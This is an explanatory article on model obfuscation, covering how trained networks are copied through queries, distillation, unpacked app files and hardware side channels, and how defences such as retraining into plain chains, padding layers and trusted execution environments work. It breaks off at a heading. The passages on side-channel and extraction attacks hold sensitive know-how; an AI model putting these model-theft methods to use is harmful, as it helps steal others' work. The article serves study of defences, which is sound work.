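# Model obfuscation: protecting neural networks from copying, and what the protection costs

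## What can be copied from a neural network, and what does obfuscation hide?

Model obfuscation is a group of techniques for protecting trained neural networks against copying. The owner alters the network, or the answers it returns, so that legitimate users can still use it as before but a thief gets little of value. The name comes from software, where programmers have long scrambled code so that a computer can still run it but a rival can hardly read it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepObfuscation* and described their work as a first attempt.

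Companies worry about copying because a good network is expensive to make, requiring labelled data, computing time and skilled designers, while copying one may take no more than unpacking an app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on phones, describes how developers now ship generative models as well as image recognisers to the device itself, for privacy, speed and offline use. Anyone who has the device then has a copy of the whole network.

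### One small classifier

*Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues, 2022) includes tests on a network small enough to analyze by hand. It sorts images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard public collection, into the ten classes 0 to 9. The network is arranged in rows of units called layers. The input layer takes in 784 numbers, one for each of an image's 28 × 28 pixels. It feeds a hidden layer of 100 units called neurons, which feeds an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit.

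A neuron multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Each neuron in the hidden layer then applies ReLU, which changes a negative total to zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The network has 784 × 100 weights going into the hidden layer, 100 × 10 coming out of it and 110 biases. That makes 79,510 numbers, or about 318 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers and how they connect, which can be written down without knowing any of those numbers. For this network, "784-100-10, fully connected, ReLU" describes nearly all of the architecture.

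The ten totals at the output are called scores. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If sᵢ is the score for digit i, then

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉)).

Suppose the image shows a 7, and the scores are 6 for "7", 4 for "1", 3 for "9" and 0 for every other digit. Softmax gives 83 per cent to "7", 11 per cent to "1", 4 per cent to "9" and about 0.2 per cent to each of the rest. An app may show its user all ten probabilities or only the winning label. The full set is much more useful to a thief than the label alone, because the small probabilities give information about which digits resemble each other.

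Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs labelled images through the network and measures the error with a loss function. For classifiers this is usually the average cross-entropy over all training images, which *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives as the quantity that training minimises. The cross-entropy for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. For the 7 above, it is −ln 0.83, or about 0.18; if the network had put only 10 per cent on "7", it would have been 2.3. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average. After 40 passes over the data, the digit reader of Grailoo and colleagues labelled 97.42 per cent of test images correctly.

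Stolen weights are so valuable because a thief can fine-tune them, which means continuing to train the network on new data. Xu and colleagues took a network that could sort small photographs into ten classes and fine-tuned it on a different photo collection with only 500 labelled images per class. It reached 77.94 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.67 per cent for a network trained from random weights. Retraining only the last layer of the existing network reached 72.91 per cent. A thief therefore needs far less data of his own, even for a task the owner did not train the network to do.

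Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Engineers devised it to compress a large "teacher" into a smaller "student", but it works equally well for a thief. Grailoo and colleagues describe an attacker who sends inputs to the owner's model, records its predictions, and trains a new network to reproduce them, without ever seeing the weights. For the digit reader, each record would pair an image with ten probabilities. Language models can be copied in the same way. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes how an imitator fine-tunes a student to make the teacher's written outputs as probable as possible. If the teacher also shows its reasoning trace, the steps it writes before its final answer, the student has much more text to train on. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*,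 mention replicas that came close to GPT-3.5 with minimal resources.

### Three things to steal

A thief may want to copy a network's architecture, its trained weights or its behaviour. The behaviour is the mapping from inputs to outputs, which a copy may compute in a different way. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights also has the behaviour, because they can run the network.

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the digit reader's 100 hidden neurons, along with their weights, does not change its output for any image. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings, each with a different weight table. So a thief who imitates the network's behaviour perfectly may have weights that look nothing like the owner's. Many of the defences also use this freedom to change the weights without changing the behaviour.

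Researchers disagree about whether the architecture or the weights are more worth protecting. Xu and colleagues put the value of an image network largely in the design of the layers that pick out visual features, and they treat copying that structure as a form of piracy in itself. Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MimosaNet*, reply that most industrial products use published architectures, so their owners are mainly concerned with protecting the learned weights. Grailoo and colleagues agree. This seems right for ordinary products such as the digit reader, whose 784-100-10 architecture is not worth stealing, but a company with a new design of its own has reason to protect the architecture too. A known architecture also makes other attacks easier, so even owners of ordinary networks have some reason to conceal theirs.

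### Three ways in

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by what the attacker can access. Attackers with query access can send inputs and read answers, as any customer of a paid online service does. Others may have a side channel, such as a chip's timing, memory traffic or power draw. Others may hold the device that stores the network and can take its software apart. Combined with the three things worth stealing, these three kinds of access make nine problems, which differ greatly in difficulty.

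A network's behaviour is the easiest thing to copy through queries, by distillation. Weights are harder to copy, but a thief can calculate them exactly for simple models. Suppose the digit reader had no hidden layer and gave only the probability p that an image is a 7. Then ln(p/(1 − p)) would equal the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias, so each answer would give one linear equation in 785 unknowns. With 785 suitable images, which need not look like digits, the thief could solve for all of them exactly. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2022), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, put the number of queries needed for such equation-solving at one to four per parameter. The method fails on networks with hidden layers, because the equations change whenever a neuron crosses from zero to positive. Attackers have found ways to trace those crossings in ReLU networks and have replicated some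 networks exactly, but Zhao and colleagues judge the approach impractical at large scale. Oliynyk and colleagues also describe an attack that trains a separate model to guess a network's architecture from its answers.

Side channels mostly expose the design. In the digit reader, the hidden layer needs 78,400 multiplications and the output layer 1,000, so a record of the chip's activity would show a long burst and a short one. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can do this for larger networks. He runs many random networks on an identical chip, records the timing, memory and cache activity of each, and trains a predictor to turn such a recording into a sequence of layers. He then works out the size of each layer. *DeepTheft* (2023) lists sources that attackers have used, including power, electromagnetic emissions, the computer's internal bus and the performance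 counters of graphics chips, only some of which require physical contact with the machine. Side channels seldom reveal the weights. The same paper cites researchers who recovered those of a shallow network, but only after planting a hidden circuit in the hardware. A side channel alone doesn't give the attacker the network's behaviour either, so he must train the copied design, perhaps on answers to queries. Knowing the design still helps him. Li and colleagues cite work in which accurate knowledge of the architecture almost tripled the success of attacks with doctored inputs, which the attacker prepares on a substitute network.

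An attacker who has the device can usually get the network's design and weights together. He downloads the app, unpacks it with standard tools and looks for a file with a recognisable extension such as .tflite, the format of a common phone framework. Many developers leave that file unprotected. He also gets the network's behaviour, because he can run the file. Zhou and colleagues consider this kind of copying far more damaging than queries or side channels, which rarely give an exact copy, and their reasoning seems sound. The attacker can also run the network as often as he likes and attach instruments to the device, so he has the other two kinds of access as well.

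Closing one of these routes may leave the others open. Rounding the probabilities an app returns doesn't stop someone who has the weights from computing the exact values, and a model can still be distilled when its file is unreadable.

### What counts as obfuscation

Obfuscation means changing a network or its outputs to hide or degrade valuable information while rightful use continues. Huang and colleagues use the word only for hiding a network's structure, its weights and the way it runs on a device, and Zhou and colleagues define it in much the same way. Grailoo and colleagues apply it to predictions. Work on language models tends to use the term "antidistillation" instead, but the tradeoff is the same: a small loss to the user in exchange for a large loss to the copier.

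Many methods make function-preserving changes, which rewrite the network without changing its output for any input. The simplest is to reorder the hidden neurons. Other methods change the outputs themselves, so the owner has to decide how much change users will accept. The method in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), for instance, is meant to keep a model's reasoning fluent while making it less useful as training data.

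This definition creates two difficulties that affect ordinary software less. First, Xu and colleagues point out that people must understand a conventional program before they can modify it, whereas a thief can fine-tune a network without understanding it. Obfuscation must therefore do more than make a network unreadable. It must also make the network hard to train further or hard to run outside its intended environment. Second, Huang and colleagues note that whatever the owner hides must recombine into the original function each time an authorized user runs the network, and someone who controls the device can watch this happen.

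Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, divide protections into measures that respond to theft and measures that try to prevent it. Watermarking is a response to theft. The owner trains a secret mark into the network, such as a set of odd inputs with prearranged answers, and later uses it to show that a suspect network is theirs. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for individual marks that identify which customer leaked a copy, while Jiang and colleagues use it for recognising a network by traits it already has, without altering it. With both watermarking and fingerprinting, the thief already has a working copy, and the owner has to find it before the method can be used.

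Encryption makes the model file unreadable without the key. This protects the file in storage, but the app must decrypt the network to run it, and an attacker can then read it from memory, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues note in *NNSplitter* (2023). Access keys make a network give bad answers or refuse to start unless it receives the right key. This approach overlaps with obfuscation. Lederer and colleagues classify obfuscation of weights as access control, and NNSplitter, which Huang and colleagues classify as obfuscation, withholds the correct weights from anyone without authorisation.

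A key must be stored safely, so designers use a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system cannot read. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main forms: Intel's SGX isolates part of one program's memory, AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, and Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, runs a second system beside the normal one. In principle the entire network could go inside, and the digit reader would fit easily. But a network with eleven million weights needs about 44 megabytes, and trusted apps on a phone may have around ten. Ordinary graphics chips also lack such protection, so the computation runs on slower hardware, and *TEESlice* cites a slowdown of up to fifty times. Huang and colleagues have since described a system that runs a full language model under TrustZone with the help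 of the phone's AI chip and delays the first word by only 5 to 28 per cent. They add that phone makers have not yet widely adopted such software. These limits make it attractive to split the network, with a small secret inside the TEE and the bulk outside.

### Seven methods

The table below has one row for each method. Fragile weights fit the definition awkwardly, because a thief can read every number in the file but can't freely change them, as he would want to do to pass the network off as his own. The example for language models is *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which shifts the probabilities from which the model draws each next word.

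| Method | What the owner does | What it hides or spoils | From whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining into a simpler shape | Distils the network into a shallow, plain one and releases only that | The design, and the value of the weights for fine-tuning | Someone who holds the device and can read the file | DeepObfuscation, by Xu and colleagues |
| Adding misleading layers | Inserts, splits and widens layers without changing the output | The design | Someone who reads side channels while the network runs | NeurObfuscator, by Li and colleagues |
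| Disguising the model file | Renames layers, moves weights into program code, adds false connections | The design and the weights | Someone who unpacks the app | ModelObfuscator, by Zhou and colleagues |
| Making weights fragile | Rewrites the weights so that slight changes ruin the output | The chance to disguise a stolen copy | Someone who holds the file and wants to alter it | MimosaNet, by Szentannai and colleagues |
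| Scrambling weights | Replaces some weights with wrong values and keeps the right ones in a TEE | The correct weights | Someone who holds the device but cannot read the TEE | NNSplitter, by Zhou and colleagues |
| Blurring predictions | Cuts precision from scores or probabilities | The finer detail of the behaviour | Someone with query access | Truncation, by Grailoo and colleagues |
| Altering a language model's text | Changes word choice, or rewrites the reasoning trace | The value of the text as training data | Someone with query access | Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues |

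### How to judge a defence

The first thing to measure is the accuracy the owner gets from the network before and after obfuscation. The digit reader starts at 97.42 per cent, and a function-preserving change should leave that figure exactly the same, though a method that retrains the network or tampers with its outputs may change it. For a language model, the equivalent measures are its rate of correct answers and whether people can still read its reasoning.

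Then comes the copy's accuracy, measured on the same test images. Many papers also report fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the owner's model agree. The two can come apart. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the digit reader gets 258 wrong. A copy might also get 258 wrong, and if they were all different images the two networks would disagree on 516, for a fidelity of 94.84 per cent at equal accuracy. A thief who wants a free digit reader cares about accuracy. One who plans to study the copy for weaknesses in the original wants fidelity. (Jiang and colleagues use "fidelity" for something else again, the owner's loss of performance, so the word needs checking in each paper.)

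A defence of weights or architecture should be judged by comparing the copy's accuracy with the query-only baseline, which is the accuracy a thief could reach by querying the model alone. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, estimate this baseline by imagining the whole network inside a TEE that returns only labels, and they treat the result as the best protection any partial shielding can achieve. Suppose a thief could use queries alone to build a digit reader that is right 85 per cent of the time. A defence that limits him to 86 per cent has then done nearly all it could. If it lets him reach 95 per cent, it has mostly failed, even though his copy is still below the owner's 97.42 per cent.

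The baseline depends on its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues justify label-only answers with a check of 24 popular Android apps, all of which returned labels without probabilities. They also limit the thief's queries to fewer images than one per cent of the training set, which for MNIST would be under 600. That limit is generous to the defender when the thief owns the phone and nobody counts his queries. A higher limit raises the baseline, which makes an unchanged defence look better by comparison. A second baseline is the accuracy a thief could reach with his own data, without stealing the model. Zhou and colleagues assume in *NNSplitter* that he has little data, since otherwise he would have little reason to steal.

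Defences that protect the architecture need a different measure, because a copied architecture has no accuracy until someone trains it. In *NeurObfuscator*, Li and colleagues use the layer error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the layer sequence the attacker recovers from the true one, divided by the true length. The digit reader's sequence is fully connected, ReLU, fully connected, softmax. An attacker who recovers an extra fully connected layer and an extra ReLU has made two errors against a length of four, a rate of 0.5. The rate can exceed one if the recovered sequence is long enough. Such scores do not convert into accuracies, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) leaves side-channel attacks out of its comparisons partly because their assumptions about the attacker differ from those of query attacks.

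The remaining overheads are the extra delay for each answer and the added size, which includes the app's download, its working memory and, for methods that rely on a TEE, the scarce protected memory. These overheads are often uneven. Huang and colleagues observe that obfuscation on phones tends to add modest delay but require more memory, a larger package or special hardware.

Any figure reported for a copy depends on the attack that produced it. Low accuracy may mean that the defence is strong, or that the researchers who tested it tried only simple attacks. Xu and colleagues therefore list resilience, meaning how well a protected network resists attempts to undo the protection, separately from how much the protection initially hides.

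## Can a network be retrained into a simpler shape that hides its design?

The most direct way to hide a network's design is to keep the network private and release a substitute. In DeepObfuscation, Xu and colleagues make the substitute by training a plain, shallow network to reproduce what the original computes. Someone who unpacks the app finds a complete, working network, but its layers reveal little about how the original was built. The method hides the design well, but it protects the weights only slightly and does not protect the behaviour. Its accuracy results also come from an easy test.

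The method applies to convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. One kernel might respond to vertical edges, another to patches of red. A stack of these layers, called the feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a final fully connected layer turns the features into class scores. Most of the design work goes into the extractor. GoogLeNet sends its data through four parallel branches in each block and joins the results. ResNet adds the outputs of two branches, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to the later layers of its block. The method replaces these branching patterns with a simple chain of convolutions.

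### Why a chain can only approximate a block

Without nonlinear steps, the replacement would be exact. Suppose a row of three pixels has brightness x₁, x₂ and x₃. A first convolution with the kernel (1, −1) gives y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₃. A second with the kernel (3, 1) gives z = 3y₁ + y₂ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃. A single convolution with the kernel (3, −2, −1) therefore gives the same output for every image. Xu and colleagues prove this for any two successive convolutions, and they prove a similar rule for parallel branches. For example, if one branch uses the kernel (1, 2, 1) and another multiplies the middle pixel by 4, adding their outputs is the same as using (1, 6, 1).

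Real networks put a nonlinear step such as ReLU between layers, and the two convolutions can then no longer be merged into one. With ReLU after the first convolution, the pixels (5, 2, 0) give y = (3, 2) and z = 11. The pixels (2, 5, 0) give y = (−3, 5), which ReLU changes to (0, 5), so z = 5. The sum of the two images is (7, 7, 0). A single convolution would have to give 11 + 5 = 16 for this image, because weighted sums add up, but the two-layer network gives 7. Adding a constant term doesn't help, because an all-black image must still give 0, so the constant would have to be 0.

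So the chain has to learn an approximation. Xu and colleagues use their two rules only to decide how much of the image each part of the chain should cover. In their ResNet, for instance, each feature a block outputs depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the block's input. One 5 × 5 kernel or two successive 3 × 3 kernels can cover that patch.

### Training the imitator

The chain trains on two targets. The first is the list of features that the original extractor produces for each image, which carries much more information than a label (1,024 numbers in one of their GoogLeNets). The second is the true label, which helps to correct the chain where it fails to reproduce the features. The paper writes the aim as choosing the chain's weights w to minimise

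‖T(x) − S_w(x) + α(L_x − S′_w(x))‖.

Here x is a training image, T(x) is the original network's features for it, and S_w(x) is the chain's features. L_x is the true label, and S′_w(x) is the output when the chain's features pass through the rest of the original network. α sets how much the labels count, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. As written, the formula adds a list of 1,024 features to a list of ten class values, which is impossible. In practice the researchers alternated between the two targets, which amounts to using two separate losses.

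Imitating a very deep extractor all at once is hard, so the training has two rounds. DenseNet-121 has four blocks, with 12, 24, 48 and 32 convolutional layers. In the first round, the owner replaces the blocks one at a time with chains of 3, 4, 2 and 2 layers, freezing the rest of the network while each chain trains. The owner starts with the block nearest the image so that later replacements can make up for the errors of earlier ones. In the second round, the owner fine-tunes the resulting 11-layer chain.

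That chain still reveals how many features each original block output, because each replacement had to output the same number. In the second round, a five-layer chain learns to imitate the whole 11-layer extractor at once, which removes those inner sizes. The released network then reveals only the image size, the number of final features and the number of classes.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. They also fine-tuned each network, as a thief might, on two other collections, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL10 (ten classes), which both have 500 labelled training images per class. Each cell below gives the figure for the original network, then for the chain that replaced it.

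| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Size (MB) | Time per image (µs) | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 90.83% → 90.92% | 2.51 → 2.49 | 17.85 → 7.01 | 66.50% → 63.59% | 79.15% → 77.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.94% → 91.04% | 43.36 → 11.38 | 10.50 → 5.17 | 66.92% → 64.77% | 78.86% → 75.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.14% → 90.31% | 4.24 → 4.21 | 35.53 → 5.52 | 67.16% → 62.91% | 78.45% → 76.90% |

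The accuracy gains are between 9 and 17 test images out of 10,000. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, puts the typical standard deviation between training runs on this dataset at 0.14 percentage points, so these gains could easily be luck, and "no loss" of accuracy is a fair description. The speed gain is real, with inference time falling by 51 to 84 per cent. This defence is unusual because it makes the owner's product faster.

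### What the thief still gets

The claim about hiding the design is the strongest one, because the released file does not contain the original architecture and many different originals could have led to the same chain. Faint traces of the original may survive in the chain's answers, since other researchers have trained models that predict a network's design from its answers alone. Xu and colleagues did not test for such traces.

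Imitation copies a network's function without its structure, so it can hide more than the network's design. *IDEA* (2024) starts with three expert networks, one that classifies well and two fakes. Anyone who received all three could find the real one by testing them, so the owner distils them into a single network that performs about as well as the set. The paper argues that an adversary can't extract the real expert from this network.

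The protection of the weights is much weaker. Fine-tuning the obfuscated chain instead of the original network lowers a thief's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.3 percentage points, or 1.5 to 6.3 per cent in relative terms. But Xu and colleagues got only 58.67 per cent from a ResNet trained on STL10 from random weights. Fine-tuning the original ResNet improves on that by 20 points, and fine-tuning the obfuscated one by 17. For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100, training from scratch gave 58.49 per cent, and the gains are 8 points and 5. Such a small loss is a weak deterrent, since the thief keeps most of the benefit of stealing.

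Xu and colleagues expect the penalty to grow on harder tasks, and they suggest that an owner could train several chains and release the accurate one that fine-tunes worst. They also consider, but didn't run, an attack in which a thief tries to undo the damage by training a stronger network to imitate the chain. They regard the thief's need for a strong design and good data as barriers. But strong designs are public, including all three in the experiment, and the thief can use the chain to label any photographs he collects.

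The method does not protect the network's behaviour, because a thief can run the chain unchanged, and faster than the original.

### Were the originals good enough to be hard to match?

All three originals scored about 91 per cent, roughly two to five points below what other people got with these or similar designs. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) reached 95.28 per cent with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the usual augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Without augmentation they got 89.37 per cent, so its absence may explain the originals' low scores. Stanford DAWN's public benchmark lists a lightly modified ResNet-18 that reached 94.34 per cent in under six minutes of training in April 2018. In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) got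 95.49 per cent from a DenseNet with only 0.8 million weights. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a collection of trained image filters, lists 92.91 per cent for GoogLeNet, 92.92 for ResNet-18 and 93.78 for DenseNet-121.

That matters because a plain chain can reach 91 per cent without a teacher. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), Urban, Geras and colleagues trained a chain of four convolutional layers on labels alone and got 91.75 per cent, more than any network in the table above. That chain had ten million weights, but Jordan has since trained a chain of seven convolutions with 1.97 million weights to 94.01 per cent in 3.29 seconds on one graphics chip. It gets 93.2 per cent if it sees each test image only once. Xu and colleagues report no run in which their chains trained on labels alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the imitation contributed.

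The later work also suggests that the method could have passed a harder test. With wider layers and longer training, Jordan got the plain chain to 95.01 per cent, close to a well-trained ResNet-18. To reach 96 per cent, he added a third convolution to each block and a ResNet-style shortcut around the last two. He found that the shortcut helped, so some of the branching that the method removes does seem to be useful at higher accuracies.

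Obfuscation by imitation is useful when a plain chain can match the original network, but only by learning from it. If the chain can learn the task equally well from labels, the secret design had little value, and if it can't match the design even with a teacher, hiding the design reduces accuracy.

### How shallow can an imitator be?

In some cases, a network can be retrained into a simpler shape. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes an example using TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings in which the network must identify the sounds. A network with a single hidden layer and about 12 million weights had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when trained on labels, but 21.6 per cent when trained to imitate the averaged scores of an ensemble of nine deep networks. A network with three hidden layers and the same number of weights did slightly worse, at 21.9 per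 cent.

Their imitator trained on the teacher's scores before softmax, which preserve differences that the probabilities obscure. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 for three classes give the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, and the first two probabilities are so tiny that a student trained on the probabilities would ignore those classes. Ba and Caruana also put a linear layer in the middle of the network to speed up training. They point out that it can be merged into the next layer afterwards, by the same arithmetic that collapses two linear convolutions into one.

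Imitation was harder on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the shallow network needed one convolutional layer and about 70 million weights, and still had an error rate of 15.1 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent for its teacher. Using an ensemble of four teachers reduced the shallow network's error rate to 14.2 per cent.

Urban and colleagues then tested how simple a student network could be. Their teacher was an ensemble of 16 deep networks with 93.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they tuned every student's settings automatically so that careless training would not explain a poor result. Students with no convolutional layer reached at most 74.3 per cent, even with up to 31.6 million weights. One convolutional layer gave 87.7 per cent, two gave 90.3, three gave 92.3 and four gave 92.6. Depth mattered more than size, as the largest student with one convolutional layer did slightly worse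 than the smallest with two, which had only a million weights.

The same experiments show that imitation is useful only in a narrow range. At ten million weights, it added 2.7 points to the accuracy of a chain with one convolutional layer, compared with learning from labels, but that chain was too shallow to match a deep network. A chain with four layers came close, at 92.6 per cent against 92.78 for the best single deep network, but imitation added only 0.8 points. The five-layer chains of Xu and colleagues are also in the range where a teacher adds little, which is one more reason to doubt that imitation contributed much to their accuracy.

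None of this proves that a shallow imitator has to lose accuracy on images. By a classical theorem, one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary. The losses come from limited size and imperfect training, and an owner with a better training method might avoid them. Xu and colleagues concede that their method can't avoid a loss when the owner has already compressed the network, because it has no spare capacity.

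### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every word draw on information from the words before it. Some transformers still work when they are made much shallower. *Shallow-π* (2026) distils a transformer that controls a robot into one with far fewer layers, and reports the best trade-off between speed and performance among the methods it compared in simulation.

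*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2, an early language model, with DistilGPT-2, a distilled version that has half the layers. It traces circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out a particular task. One circuit broke down completely in the smaller model. Another survived because distillation had moved its late-layer components into the upper layers of the smaller model. An owner who tests only overall accuracy could therefore release a network that has lost a specific skill.

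Whether a deep network can be retrained into a shallower one depends largely on how much it uses its depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on stories about family relationships and found that they generally used more of their layers when the chain of relations was longer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, and from a distilled version of it. On school mathematics problems, both models lost the most accuracy when early and middle layers were removed, 0.6 or more in the worst cases, while the late layers mattered less. On logic problems, however, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that 16 and 32 layers did no better than eight unless training included an additional corrective objective. A shallow network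 could replace a deep one trained without that objective and perform just as well.

Changing the type of layer is riskier. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares transformers with linear models such as Mamba2, which compress text as they read it. The linear models did poorly on questions that needed more than two linked steps of reasoning, because errors in the early steps compounded. Disguising a transformer as a linear model would probably make it less accurate on such questions.

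He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that imitation must lose accuracy in one case. One pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of successive steps, however long the input is. A model that writes a reasoning trace feeds each word back in for the next pass, so a long trace gives it many more successive steps. The paper calls a computation shallow if its number of successive steps stays fixed as the input grows and its size doesn't grow too fast. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy any shallow computation can reach on it.

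Now suppose a shallow imitator writes traces that resemble the model's. Its imitation error η is 0 if it produces every trace with the same probability as the model, and 1 if the two never produce the same trace. The theorem states that

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time and the ceiling for shallow computations is 60 per cent. If the model answers from the imitator's trace instead of its own, its accuracy falls by at most η. But the imitator plus one answering pass is itself a shallow computation, so its accuracy can't exceed 60 per cent. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by at least 35 percentage points, which means η is at least 0.35.

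For some tasks the ceiling is no better than guessing. One such task uses 60 particular ways of rearranging five objects. The model reads a list of these rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing them all in order, so a guess is right one time in 60. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. The models that wrote down the running result solved every length. Those that answered directly did well only on short lists, though deeper networks stayed accurate on longer lists than shallow ones did. An owner who cuts layers therefore reduces the number of steps the network can handle without writing down intermediate results.

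The theorem doesn't rule out cutting layers, because it counts any transformer of fixed depth as shallow, whether it has six layers or sixty. A shorter network that still writes its trace may work well. But an imitator that skips the trace can't match the model on a task where the ceiling is below the model's accuracy. Open reasoning models also depended heavily on their traces in practice. When He and colleagues erased the traces, accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 0.52 to 0.82. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, so a purpose-built imitator might lose less. An owner who swaps a reasoning model for a shallower one will usually have to let the replacement write out its reasoning, which anyone holding the device can read.

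## Can added layers mislead someone who reads the design from the hardware?

Instead of retraining to get a plainer network, the owner can keep the network and add layers that do no useful work, so that an attacker who watches the chip records the wrong design. This works well against an attacker who assumes the recorded design is the real one. An attacker who knows how the owner pads networks can undo much of the padding, and in some tests the padded design turned out better than the real one.

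### How an attacker reads a design from a chip

Memory traffic alone can reveal the layer sizes of a simple network. Suppose the digit reader runs on a chip that fetches its data from a separate memory. Encryption hides the data, but the attacker can see how many bytes the chip reads or writes, and at which addresses. He sees the chip read 3,136 bytes and then 313,600 bytes, and write 400. It then reads the same 400 bytes back, along with 4,000 others, and writes 40. When the chip reads back something it has just written, the next layer has begun. At four bytes per number, the 400 bytes are the outputs of 100 neurons, and the 313,600 bytes are 78,400 weights, or 784 per neuron. The last 40 bytes are ten scores. If we ignore biases, the attacker can now tell that the layer sizes are 784-100-10 without seeing any weights.

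*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) lists four quantities that leak in this way: the volume of data, the number of times the chip reads the same item, the distance in bytes between writing an item and reading it back, and the time taken. Convolutional layers have more unknowns than the digit reader's layers, so attackers use these measurements to set up and solve a system of equations.

Layers are harder to identify on graphics chips, because a compiler merges small operations into larger ones before the network runs. Attackers there usually train a predictor instead, on recordings of many random networks running on an identical chip. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes an early version of this attack, now better known as DeepSniffer. Each recording is a trace, a list with one row per operation that gives, for example,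 its duration and the bytes it read and wrote. The attacker generated the networks, so he knows their layers and can train the predictor on pairs of trace and layer sequence. The predictor is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. He then feeds in the target's trace and gets back a sequence such as convolution, convolution, pooling, fully connected. (Pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by averaging small patches or keeping the largest value in each.) Finally he works out the layer sizes. One layer's output is the next one's input, so each size he finds also gives him one in the neighbouring layer.

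Random noise in the trace does little to stop an attacker from reading the design. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites a layer error rate of 0.08 for DeepSniffer, rising to 0.16 with up to 30 per cent noise.

What the attacker can measure matters more. Li and colleagues rebuilt the attack with 12,000 random networks. The predictor's error rate was between 0.08 and 0.30 when it had only the duration of each operation. Adding memory traffic and the cache counters, which record how often the chip finds data in its fast on-chip memory, reduced the rate to at most 0.013.

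An attacker can sometimes work out a network's design without touching the machine. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes attacks by one cloud customer on another who shares the same processor. In one, called Flush+Reload, the attacker clears a piece of shared program code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. A quick load means the victim used the code in the meantime. If the code belongs to a common library for multiplying matrices, the pattern of use reveals the network's layers. Another attack measures the delays when a shared graphics chip switches between customers' jobs. An attacker who has the device can also attach a probe to its power line or pick up its electromagnetic emissions.

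An ordinary user can query the power draw and temperature of Nvidia's graphics chips. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer translating a sentence leaves a staircase pattern in the power readings, because it has to process a longer text for each new word it writes. They recorded 100 two-minute traces from each of eight public language models and trained a predictor on 80 per cent of them. It identified the right family of models 89 per cent of the time on average. Within two of the families, it then had to predict only one feature, which was the number of layers in one and the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another) in the other, and it always got this right. Running other jobs on the same chip barely reduced its accuracy. But the predictor can only choose among designs it was trained on, so it couldn't describe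 a new one.

Hardware can also leak a network's weights. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from a graphics chip's electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) also lists newer chips that compute inside memory, whose fixed access patterns reveal the type of each layer. Adding layers to a network hides only its design, so it would not by itself keep the weights secret.

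### Eight ways to pad a network

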